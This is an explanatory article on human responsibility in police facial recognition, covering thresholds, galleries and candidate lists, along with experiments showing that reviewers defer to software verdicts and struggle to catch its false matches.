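# Human responsibility for decisions in facial recognition systems

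## The steps of a face search and who decides at each

Facial recognition software turns each face into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares templates to produce a score for how similar the faces are. Phones use it to recognise their owners, passport gates use it to check travellers, and police use it to identify people caught on camera. In 2024, police in England and Wales searched saved images 252,798 times and scanned 4.6 million faces with live street cameras, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

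Facial recognition software sometimes picks the wrong person, who may then be locked up. Police forces, legislators and vendors tend to respond to this worry by saying that the software only suggests and a person decides. In its *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests on the algorithm it has chosen for a new national police search service, the Home Office states, "No decisions will be made by the algorithm." It adds that trained operators will make their own decisions on the system's suggestions and that an investigating officer will follow up any match. Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that no action follows from the software's output until a person has approved it.

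Whether the assurance is true depends on what counts as a decision. A face search involves many decisions, and reviewing the final pictures is only one of them.

### Checking one face and searching many

When a phone checks its owner, it compares one face with one stored face. This is verification, or one-to-one comparison. The police usually have a face and no name, so their software compares the face with everyone in a collection. This is identification, or one-to-many comparison, and it is much easier to get wrong. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) points out that identification needs a stricter setting than verification to give the same protection against a false match, where the software reports a match between two different people.

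The chance of a false match grows with the number of faces searched. If software wrongly matches a share *f* of all pairs of different people (the false match rate) and compares a stranger with *N* stored faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. Edakoth and colleagues report that modern software can keep *f* below one in a million on good photographs while missing fewer than one true match in a hundred. At one in a million, a phone would open for one stranger in a million. A street camera at the same setting, with a list of 10,000 wanted people, would wrongly flag about one passer-by in a hundred. A search of the 16.5 million facial records that POST gives for Britain's Police National Database would return 16 or 17 wrong faces on average. Real comparisons are not independent,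 since some people have more lookalikes than others, but these estimates are of the right scale.

Anyone who quotes an error rate therefore has to say whether it applies to a single comparison or a whole search. *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis* (2024) explains that the international testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, uses "false match rate" for single comparisons and "false positive identification rate" for whole searches. The Home Office's guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), gives a whole-search rate. In independent tests with 10,000 images on the list, a passer-by who was not on it had at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, which is about one false match in 60 million comparisons.

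### From the photograph to the arrest

In one example from the guide, a woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of the man to a custody photograph that was 14 years old, and arrested him 48 hours later.

A face search starts with a person choosing a picture. Investigators collect footage from street cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media, and send an image of the person they want to identify, called the probe, to someone trained in the software. The choice of image matters because, as POST notes, the software does worse with blurred, distorted or half-hidden faces. The software also can't determine whether the person in the image was involved in the incident, so if the investigator picks out a bystander by mistake, even a correct match will produce the bystander's name.

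The next choice is the gallery, the stored photographs that the software compares with the probe. People make this choice too, mostly long before the crime. The police could find the man from the bus stop because officers had photographed him after an arrest 14 years earlier. Without that photograph, a system that lists the most similar faces would still have produced a list, but only of other people. Changing the gallery changes who can come under suspicion. According to POST, it emerged in 2024 that forces had also been searching the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people, most of whom presumably never expected to be in a police search.

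The threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a match. Scores commonly run from 0 to 1, and some British police set the threshold for their live cameras at 0.6. A score measures likeness on one product's own scale, so 0.6 does not mean that the software is 60% sure. Different algorithms use fundamentally different scales, which Edakoth and colleagues had to work around. To find out how often a threshold produces false matches, testers run the software on many pairs of different people and count how many score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

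No technical fact determines where to set the threshold. The Home Office accepts in its guide that the police, as users of the system, have to decide what balance is right. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit that advises the US government, assigns the setting to the system administrator. For the new national service, the Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory tests, and leaves later national changes to the police as operational policy. Someone in an office therefore decides once for thousands of searches, and the person who later looks at the faces works with the threshold already set.

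The software does the comparison. It finds the face in the image, extracts features and makes a template. In the standard design that *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) describes, it also checks the quality of the sample. It then scores the template against those in the gallery. No person watches these steps or could do them by hand.

A search of saved images produces a candidate list, which shows the most similar faces in order. A trained operator, the reviewer, looks through the list and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe. Live camera systems produce an alert with two pictures, which a nearby officer compares. Some officers in Wales also have a phone app for photographing a person who cannot or will not give a name. Whoever designs the process chooses whether to include this kind of human review. MITRE lists human adjudicators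 as part of many face recognition systems, but not all. For example, a phone unlocks without anyone checking the match.

If the reviewer concludes that two photographs show the same man, the match goes to an investigating officer, who looks at the images again and considers the other evidence to work out whether that man committed the offence. The officer needs corroboration, which is evidence that does not derive from the face match. A phone record that puts the man at the bus stop would count, but his strong resemblance to the attacker would not, because the search selected him for that resemblance.

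The last step is to act, and the software has no part in it. Officers decide whether to arrest a suspect, or whether to approach and talk to someone in the street.

### Five subsystems, five levels of automation

ISO/IEC 19795-1 divides a biometric system into five subsystems: data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. Edakoth and colleagues explain that Howard, Rabbitt, Shuggi and Sirotin, three of whom also worked on the 2026 study, proposed giving each subsystem its own level of automation. The engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already set out ten levels of automation in 2000. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarizes the scale as running from a computer that offers no assistance to one that makes all the decisions with no human input.

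This is more useful than asking whether a person is "in the loop", since the answer differs from one subsystem to the next. For the British systems it comes out roughly like this:

| Subsystem | Search of a saved image | Live cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Data capture | An investigator picks the probe | The camera takes every passing face |
| Signal processing | Software | Software |
| Data storage | Police photograph people on arrest; the database keeps the images | Police draw up a watchlist for each operation and delete it afterwards |
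| Comparison | Software | Software |
| Decision | Software ranks the faces; an operator reviews those on the list | Software applies the threshold; an officer reviews the alerts |

Officials and engineers use the word "decision" differently for the step in the bottom row. Edakoth and colleagues write that a reviewer must wait for the algorithm to finish the comparison and make a decision. To an engineer, reporting a match is a decision. The Home Office's sentence can only refer to a later one, such as whether the match is right or whether to make an arrest. Read that way, the sentence is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what the software determines.

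### The faces that nobody reviews

In the usual arrangement, which Edakoth and colleagues call "sequential", the reviewer can start only after the algorithm has finished. Alternatively, a person and an algorithm can judge the same pair of faces separately, and someone then combines their answers. This works for a single pair but is impractical for a database of millions, so the software goes first and the reviewer sees only the faces it passes on.

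A perfect reviewer would reject every false alert but could not find the people the algorithm missed, except by happening to know their faces. Suppose that 100 people on a watchlist walk past a police camera. In the tests that the Home Office cites, the algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the list, so one would expect it to produce 89 correct alerts and miss 11 people. The police would then find 89 people if officers accepted every correct alert, or 85 if they wrongly rejected four.

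Police rely solely on the machine for everyone who does not trigger an alert, and this part of the process is at the top of the ten-level scale. The Home Office guide's statement that police "never rely solely on a machine" is true only for alerts.

On the street, there is a good reason not to have an officer look at every face. Almost everyone who passes the camera is on no watchlist, and the system deletes their biometric data at once. Having an officer check them all would be slower and much more intrusive. The argument is weaker for a saved image from a crime scene, because there a missed match can help cause a false one. If the culprit scores too low to make the candidate list, or was never in the gallery, then every face the reviewer sees belongs to an innocent person, and the only right answer is "none of these". The reviewer cannot know whether the list includes the culprit. An investigator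 can search again with a better frame of the footage, but the new search has the same limits.

### Deciding and answering for it

Saying that a person is responsible for a match can mean that they made the decision, or that they have to answer for it by explaining it, taking the blame, or perhaps losing a job or a lawsuit. The assurance that "a person decides" relies on the two usually going together, but a person can have one kind of responsibility without the other.

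Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people take the blame for a system's failure and so protect its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. During the emergency, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because their readings suggested that too much water was flowing. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and nothing there showed that a worker had left certain valves in the wrong position two days before. Plant management had also left a known problem with clogged filters unfixed. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page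 headline.

Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, or that every automated system produces a scapegoat. For example, when the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish also writes only about public blame, not legal liability.

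This partly fits a reviewer of face matches. She did not choose the probe, the gallery or the threshold. She sees faces that the software selected because they resemble the probe, and she may have little else to go on. If the man she identifies turns out to be innocent, her name is on the match, while whoever set the threshold is unlikely to be mentioned. But she also has the important power to say no. If she had decent images, enough time and a supervisor who accepts "no match" as an answer, then she did make the decision, and it is reasonable to ask her to answer for it. Without those things, she is closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, though she would be called a "human in the loop" in both cases.

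### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and good pictures may not use her power to reject a match. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this problem in simulated cockpits and named it automation bias, meaning that people rely on the machine's answer instead of checking for themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's report on the work for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In one of her experiments, students followed wrong instructions from an aid about four times out of six, although they knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not.

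In a face search, commission errors are the ones that endanger an innocent person. The reviewer confirms a false match, perhaps overlooking a scar or the shape of an ear, or the investigator discounts an alibi because "the system" has identified the suspect. An omission error might occur when an officer beside a live camera stops watching the crowd and misses a face she would otherwise have recognised. But reviewers never see most of the faces that the software passes over, so those omissions result from the system's design rather than a reviewer's inattention.

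The usual safeguards are training and a check by a second person, and the Home Office promises both. Research on automation gives some reason to doubt that they are enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, can affect teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. They also found that a related problem, complacency, sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they are likely to in a busy police office.

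Training is still useful. A reviewer who mistakes a similarity score for a probability will go wrong even without automation bias, and the US Department of Justice advises law enforcement agencies to train staff to interpret scores and judge results. For automation bias itself, the department recommends changing system configurations and policy. An agency might, for example, hide the score until the reviewer has written down her own opinion. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, such changes are a better way to address automation bias than training.

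Their review covered many kinds of automated aid. Comparing faces may be a special case, because people have a natural ability to do it and might trust their own judgement over an aid's result. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this and found that an algorithm's result also shifts reviewers' judgements of faces.

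## Experiments on whether reviewers follow the software's answer

Howard and colleagues recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland in May 2019. The volunteers had come to try out biometric devices, and at the end of each session they completed a paper booklet of face pairs. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the faces were of different people, through "not sure", to "absolutely certain" they were of the same person. There was no time limit, but most people finished within 15 minutes.

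Twelve pairs of photographs counted towards the results, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. To make the task hard, the researchers used a commercial algorithm to find similar photographs of different people and dissimilar photographs of the same person. They added two pairs showing celebrities to check that volunteers understood the task, and excluded 33 volunteers who got those wrong.

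One group saw only the faces. A second group also saw a label for each pair, supposedly a computer's decision, that read either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. A third group saw the same labels but believed that another person had made the decisions. The researchers had made up the labels. In each group that saw them, half of the volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same person" and the other half saw it labeled "different people", so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

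The table counts every answer from "somewhat certain this is the same person" upwards as accepting a match. It combines the computer's and the person's labels because they had almost the same effect.

| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
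| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The third column matters most for an innocent suspect. Volunteers wrongly accepted 17% of the different-person pairs as matches when the pairs were labelled "different people" and 25% when they were labelled "same person". A police reviewer's situation is always similar to the "same person" condition, because the software only passes on faces that it has scored as similar.

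Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 73% with one label and 75% with the other. The "same person" label led people to accept more true matches but also more false ones. Because the booklet had equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the two effects roughly cancelled out in the total score.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people see a difference from how readily they report one. In this theory, a reviewer works rather like the software. Each pair of photographs gives her some impression of likeness, and she answers "same" if the impression is stronger than a level she has set, usually without knowing it. Two photographs of one person give a stronger impression on average than photographs of two people, but the ranges overlap, so she will make some mistakes wherever she sets the level.

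Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that she accepts and *F* the share of different-person pairs that she accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The two measures, in the form that Edakoth and colleagues also use, are:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell pairs of images of the same person from pairs of different people. It is zero if she is guessing. The criterion, c, measures her bias towards one answer. It is positive if she leans towards "different", negative if she leans towards "same", and zero if she has no bias.

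For the "same person" label, *z*(0.72) is about 0.58 and *z*(0.25) is about −0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.25 and a c of 0.05. For the "different people" label, the same calculation gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.27. (The published values of d′ differ slightly because of rounding.) The labels therefore moved the criterion by 0.22 and left sensitivity about the same. They changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", without making people better at telling the faces apart.

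A shift like this can still improve a reviewer's score if the software's suggestions are usually right. A reviewer who leans towards "same" whenever the software reports a match will get more true matches right without being any better at comparing faces. She will also accept more of the software's false matches.

Howard and colleagues describe the shift as "a full step" along the seven-point scale, but the mean difference between the two labels was 0.39 of a step, and it was statistically significant for six of the twelve pairs. The full step applies to the middle of the scale, where people who read "same person" were about as likely to say they were somewhat certain of a match as people who read "different people" were to say they were not sure. On a doubtful pair, that shift could turn "no match" into a lead.

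The volunteers said beforehand that they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces more than a computer's (18% against 8%). Yet labels from either source swayed them about equally. The gap in false acceptances between the two labels was 8.7 percentage points when the verdict came from a computer and 8.3 when it came from a person. So some of what is called automation bias may be a more general deference to any earlier answer. This is a problem for the common safeguard of having a second officer check the match, because knowing the first officer's decision could sway her in the same way.

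In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants learned what a super-recogniser, a person with an exceptional memory for faces, had supposedly decided before them. Their accuracy and confidence shifted towards that fictional decision, and participants who were better at recognising faces were no less affected.

### When the label is wrong

The Maryland experiment built on an earlier one about passport gates, where a border officer watches a screen showing whether the software has matched each traveller to a passport. For *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three versions of the experiment, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed two different people, because impostors are rare at real borders. In the first two versions, 60% of the labels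 were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved".

In the first version, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but the students could not entirely do so. On pairs showing different people, they answered 69% correctly when the label was right and 61% when it was wrong. On pairs showing the same person, the figures were 81% and 72%.

The instructions in the second version were closer to what an agency might give its staff. The researchers told students that most labels were correct but some were not, and asked them to check each pair carefully. When the pair showed two different people, students got 69% right if the label was "unresolved". Accuracy was almost the same, at 70%, when the label correctly read "different", but fell to 48% when it wrongly read "same".

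In the third version, Fysh and Bindemann first taught students to trust the labels. No label was wrong in the first two-thirds of the task, and in the first third students were also told after each answer whether they were right. Once wrong labels appeared, students were 39 percentage points less accurate on pairs of different people when the label was wrong than when it was right. This is the study's most alarming result but also its least reliable, because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label in the final part, so the figure rests on 30 answers. The set-up is still realistic, since someone who works with good software may see correct answers for months before the first mistake.

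Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might have drawn students' attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues replicated the bias in a larger and more varied group but disagreed about its cause. If the labels had drawn attention away from the faces, people should have become worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, and d′, which measures this ability, should have dropped. It did not drop reliably, although it was lower for the "same person" label, so there may have been a small loss.

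*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), a later study involving three of the Maryland researchers, found that the algorithm's answer influenced people's judgements more when the faces wore masks. People may rely more on the answer when they can see less of the face. If so, the danger is greater with the hooded and partly hidden faces that police often have to work with. But the super-recogniser experiment found no significant difference in the size of the bias between strong and weak video evidence, so it is not settled whether a better picture protects a reviewer from suggestion.

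### Working with a more accurate partner

The invented labels in these experiments were wrong much more often than good software would be. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) instead based its labels on the output of a real algorithm, adding a few errors because the algorithm made too few to study. In two of its five experiments, with 101 participants in total, people averaged 76% accuracy alone and 85% with help from a simulated system that was 97.6% accurate. Across the series, the help improved people's scores, but they did worse than the system would have alone, because they accepted its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

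Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 American adults online to see whether trust explained the pattern. Participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 after seeing the system's verdict. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 95% of the time. Its two mistakes in 40 pairs were one rejected true match and one accepted false match. Participants' average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the system's help, which was still below the system's own 95%.

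Eight people scored 95% by copying every answer the software gave. Another eight also scored 95%, but they corrected both of the software's mistakes and overruled two of its correct answers. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a person will stop the software's mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish reviewers who caught every mistake from those who caught none.

The pairs that the system got wrong are more informative. The 130 people who said they trusted the system averaged 1.55 correct answers out of two on these pairs when they saw no verdict, and 1.06 when they saw the system's wrong one. The 30 who did not trust it went from 1.57 to 1.33. Carragher and colleagues call this result preliminary because they had not planned the comparison and it used only two pairs per person, but it fits the theory. The people who trusted the system also gained more from it overall, because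 it was usually right. An employer who selected reviewers by average score might therefore favour those who miss more of the system's errors.

Fifteen people, fewer than one in ten, got every pair right with the system's help, even though the faces turned out to be easier than the researchers had intended. The best performers were generally already good at comparing faces and also trusted the system.

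At a real border, almost every traveller matches their passport, and people tend to miss things they seldom encounter. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) examined this situation and found that automated help made people better at dealing with rare mismatches, though it could also bias them. The other experiments found the same mixture of benefit and harm, which is a reason not to conclude that reviewers would be better off without software.

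### A score or a criminal record beside the face

Choosing from a candidate list is different from judging a single pair, and reviewers often see more on the screen than the software's verdict. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two searches. Each search had a surveillance image from a real criminal investigation and three candidates supposedly found by the software, though the researchers had found them by searching the web for lookalikes. All the candidates were presumably innocent, and the right answer was "none of them".

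In one search, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. People rated the face with the highest score as most like the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the middle score and 3.2 for the lowest. But the scores made no difference when people had to name the robber, and each candidate received about a third of the choices.

In the other search, each candidate came with a random fact about his past. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Among the people who picked somebody, 51% picked the man who had committed similar crimes. Another 26% picked the man who had been in prison and so could not have done it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the prison sentence but missed the dates.

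The experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of race, so it does not show that a criminal record biases reviewers more than a score does. The faces in the search with scores were all White, while those in the search with records were all Black, and most of the participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and harder comparisons are often more open to bias.

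Bias aside, 74% of people in the search with scores and 57% in the search with records picked an innocent man, although they could have rejected all three candidates. Real candidate lists are often much longer and contain closer lookalikes.

### Hiding the score and judging first

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that agencies hide scores and criminal records from reviewers and shuffle the candidates. They did not test these measures, since they did not run the same search with the information removed. Their results give a good reason to hide criminal records, which a reviewer does not need for comparing two faces. The case for hiding scores is weaker, because the scores changed how similar the faces looked but not whom people chose.

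The best evidence on shuffling the candidate list comes from working examiners, but of fingerprints rather than faces. As Stewart and Kukucka recount, Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) secretly rearranged the results of database searches before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. If the same is true of faces, hiding the similarity score will not do much good while the list stays in order of similarity.

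Even when the list is shuffled, reviewers know that the software picked every face on it. Police deal with a similar problem in eyewitness line-ups by including people they know to be innocent. Stewart and Kukucka suggest doing the same with candidate lists, for instance by adding lookalikes who died before the crime. A reviewer who chose one of them would be making an obvious mistake, so the agency would learn something about how often its staff choose wrongly. At present, everyone on the list is a suspect, so nothing in the list shows when a reviewer has picked the wrong person.

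Another option is to show reviewers the score only after they have written down their own judgement. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used this order for all 129 American volunteers in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each volunteer gave a first answer on 78 pairs of faces, seeing the verdict of a simulated system after each one and then giving a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79% overall, but it fell on the six pairs that the system got wrong because people abandoned correct first answers.

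Judging first therefore does not stop people from following a wrong verdict. It is unknown whether it makes them less likely to, because Hua and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the verdict straight away. Their volunteers also had to give a final answer without looking at the faces again, whereas a police reviewer could go back and check.

Having reviewers answer before they see the score still has a practical advantage, because it leaves a record. If a reviewer writes "different people", sees a high score and changes her answer to "same person", a supervisor or defence lawyer can find out. How sure she was of her first answer may also show how far to rely on the second. When volunteers in the experiment had only been guessing, they switched to the system's wrong verdict on 33% of pairs. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched on 7%. The figures for correct verdicts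 were almost the same, at 30% and 7%. An agency could reasonably decide not to count a match if the reviewer was only guessing at first and chose "same person" only after seeing the score.

If reviewers make a first judgement without seeing the software's answer, someone else can also combine the two opinions afterwards. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the power of partnership* that the combined judgement can be more accurate than either the reviewer's or the software's alone if the two are similarly accurate.

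### More time, training and selection

Hua and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study time pressure. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, although people could take as long as they liked to answer. After seeing the system's verdict, volunteers changed their answers on 18% of pairs when they had two seconds to look and on 15% when they had ten. On pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. The differences between these falls were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so the smaller fall at ten seconds is weak evidence that extra time helps. An earlier attempt with an easier set of faces found a similar pattern, which was also not significant.

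Giving reviewers more time is worthwhile because it made unaided judgements more accurate, but it is unlikely to remove the bias. The volunteers in Maryland and the people who rated the candidates with random scores could take as long as they wanted, and the labels and scores still affected both groups.

None of these experiments trained people to resist the software's suggestion. The closest they came was the instruction to ignore the labels in the first Kent experiment. Wrong labels still lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, compared with about 20 when students had to check the labels. This hints at most that a warning helps, because different students took part in each version and the difference in their accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically reliable. The remaining drop in accuracy agrees with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that instructions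 do not prevent automation bias.

Training in how to compare faces is meant instead to raise sensitivity. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent. Forensic facial examiners, who compare photographs in detail and may spend weeks on a case, outperform novices, but they are a small group and may have been good at the task to begin with. Most people who run searches are not examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

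If training does little, agencies could choose reviewers by testing their ability directly, because people are poor judges of their own ability. In the trust experiment, participants' confidence in matching faces had no significant relation to their accuracy. Testing would probably give an agency more accurate reviewers, but the super-recogniser experiment suggests that the software's answer would still influence them.

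Experience with the software may even make matters worse. Carragher and colleagues found that trust in the system rose slightly after one short session, and nearly half of those who had distrusted it said afterwards that it had helped them. A police reviewer might use such a system every day for years, which could raise trust further.

These remedies have had little testing on the people who would use them. The Maryland, Kent, trust, time-pressure and candidate-list experiments all used students or members of the public. Working examiners might do better. There is some evidence that they are more cautious about declaring a match, which would protect innocent people even if a suggestion influenced examiners as much as it influences anyone else. Studies of bias in neighbouring fields are less encouraging. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced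 crime scene investigators as much as it influenced undergraduates. In another, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

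## A 2026 test of whether reviewers can catch the software's errors

Most of these experiments relied on mistakes that the researchers had invented or assigned. Real software's false matches are between people who look very alike, so they may fool the reviewer as well. In a 2026 study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth and colleagues tested reviewers on false matches that commercial software had produced.

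The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, comparing everyone with everyone else. After they excluded twins, they had a little over two million pairs of different people for each algorithm. They then found the thresholds at which each algorithm would wrongly match one pair in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds define three bands. A pair in the least strict band matches at the one-in-1,000 threshold but not at one in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band still matches at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million.

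For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. They added three true matches with low scores, each a pair of photographs of one person taken on different days. The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm on a tablet, using the same seven-point scale as in the Maryland experiment, without seeing the software's verdict. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

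Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict band, about 10% in the middle band (calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion), and 21% in the strictest. Wrong acceptances therefore more than doubled from the least strict band to the strictest, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. These results do not fit the statement by Edakoth and colleagues, in their discussion, that detection "dropped by more than half".

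Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, probably in part because nine of the 12 pairs showed different people. Anyone who noticed this imbalance would have leaned towards answering that a pair did not match.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Raising the threshold removes the false matches with the lowest scores first. These are mostly people who look only moderately alike, so a reviewer would have caught most of them anyway. With two million pairs, one would expect about 2,000 false matches at the one-in-1,000 setting and about 20 at one in 100,000, but the 20 that remain are the most convincing lookalikes.

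Software is good at finding such pairs. In the strictest band, reviewers' sensitivity was 1.24. Sensitivity on the latest version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test is between 1.64 and 1.75. The makers of this standard test used both an algorithm and human judges to select the faces.

A stricter threshold protects far more people even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's errors, so these results are no reason to loosen it. In a million comparisons between different people, the software would report 1,000 false matches at the one-in-1,000 setting, and at the rates in the experiment reviewers would let about 90 of them through. At one in 100,000, it would report ten and reviewers would let about two through. But it would be a mistake to assume that reviewers will still catch nine errors in ten after the threshold is tightened.

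Some police systems are much stricter than any tested in the experiment, such as the live cameras with about one false match in 60 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse at false match rates lower than one in a million, but they had too few photographs to get enough false matches to test this.

### Equally accurate algorithms

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing no more than about 1% of true matches at every setting. A buyer comparing them on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over another, but reviewers found some algorithms' mistakes much harder to catch than others'. The table shows the share of false matches that reviewers accepted, calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion.

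| Algorithm | Least strict band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that algorithms may differ in how much they rely on the features people use. If an algorithm and a reviewer both go by face shape, both will mistake two men with the same face shape for the same person. But if the algorithm ignores a scar or a mole, the reviewer can still spot it.

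Some independent evidence suggests that people and software make different mistakes, which matters because a reviewer who always failed on the same faces as the software would be of little use. Carragher and Hancock compared a real algorithm's scores for pairs of faces with how often people judged each pair correctly. Among pairs of different people, those with higher scores were only slightly harder for people to judge (the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.27). People were right more than 90% of the time on some pairs that the algorithm scored close to its threshold.

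About 200 people judged each algorithm's mistakes, but there were only three mistakes in each band, and a different three might have changed the ranking of the four algorithms. The advice Edakoth and colleagues draw from the ranking is still sensible. An agency choosing software should find out both how many false matches a product makes and how well people catch them.

### What a reviewer does to 1,000 matches

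Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches and 40 of them are false. At the rates for the strictest band, a reviewer would catch about 32 of the false matches and accept about 8. She would also reject about 317 of the 960 true matches. Of the roughly 650 matches she accepts, 1.3% would be false, compared with 4% of the original 1,000.

She is right about 675 of the 1,000 matches, while the software was right about 960. Whether her review is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. She rejects about ten true matches for each false one she catches. That may be worthwhile if a match is likely to lead to an arrest, but probably not at a passport gate, where each true match she rejects sends a genuine traveller to a queue.

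Real reviewers would probably reject fewer true matches than this. Most true matches score higher than those in the experiment, and seeing the software's verdict would make reviewers more willing to accept both true and false matches.

Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply the 21% to police work. All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike most CCTV images. The false matches were the hardest in each band, so typical ones should be easier. But they were drawn from only about 2,000 people, and a national database contains closer lookalikes. Trained examiners might also have caught more of the false matches.

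### Choosing from a list of strangers

The volunteers judged one pair at a time, as an officer does with an alert from a live camera. When the software instead returns a list of candidates, it does not determine which one is right, so if an innocent person comes out of the search as "the match", the reviewer made that choice.

The Australian Passport Office uses such lists to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well its staff do this. The researchers ran real application photographs through commercial software, which returned the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport images. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, usually several years old. Participants had 18 seconds to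 pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

Forty-eight students and members of the public got 47.6% of the lists right, compared with 48.1% for the 24 passport officers who check these lists for their job. Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but found no fraud. The officers had an average of eight years' service, and staff in the role check about 60 lists a day, but length of service was unrelated to accuracy.

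Extra time alone did not solve the problem. In a first experiment, 36 students could look for as long as they liked and got only 45% of the lists for adults right, and 39% of those for children. When the applicant was absent from the list, participants correctly rejected the whole list 45% of the time, according to Carragher and Hancock's summary, so they picked a stranger more than half the time.

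In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups. The photographs in that experiment were taken only minutes apart, which made the right face easier to find, but this cannot explain why people also picked so many strangers from the passport lists. White and colleagues think the software found closer lookalikes by searching a million faces than people could by searching a small collection. A stricter threshold has a similar effect because it also leaves the reviewer with only the closest lookalikes.

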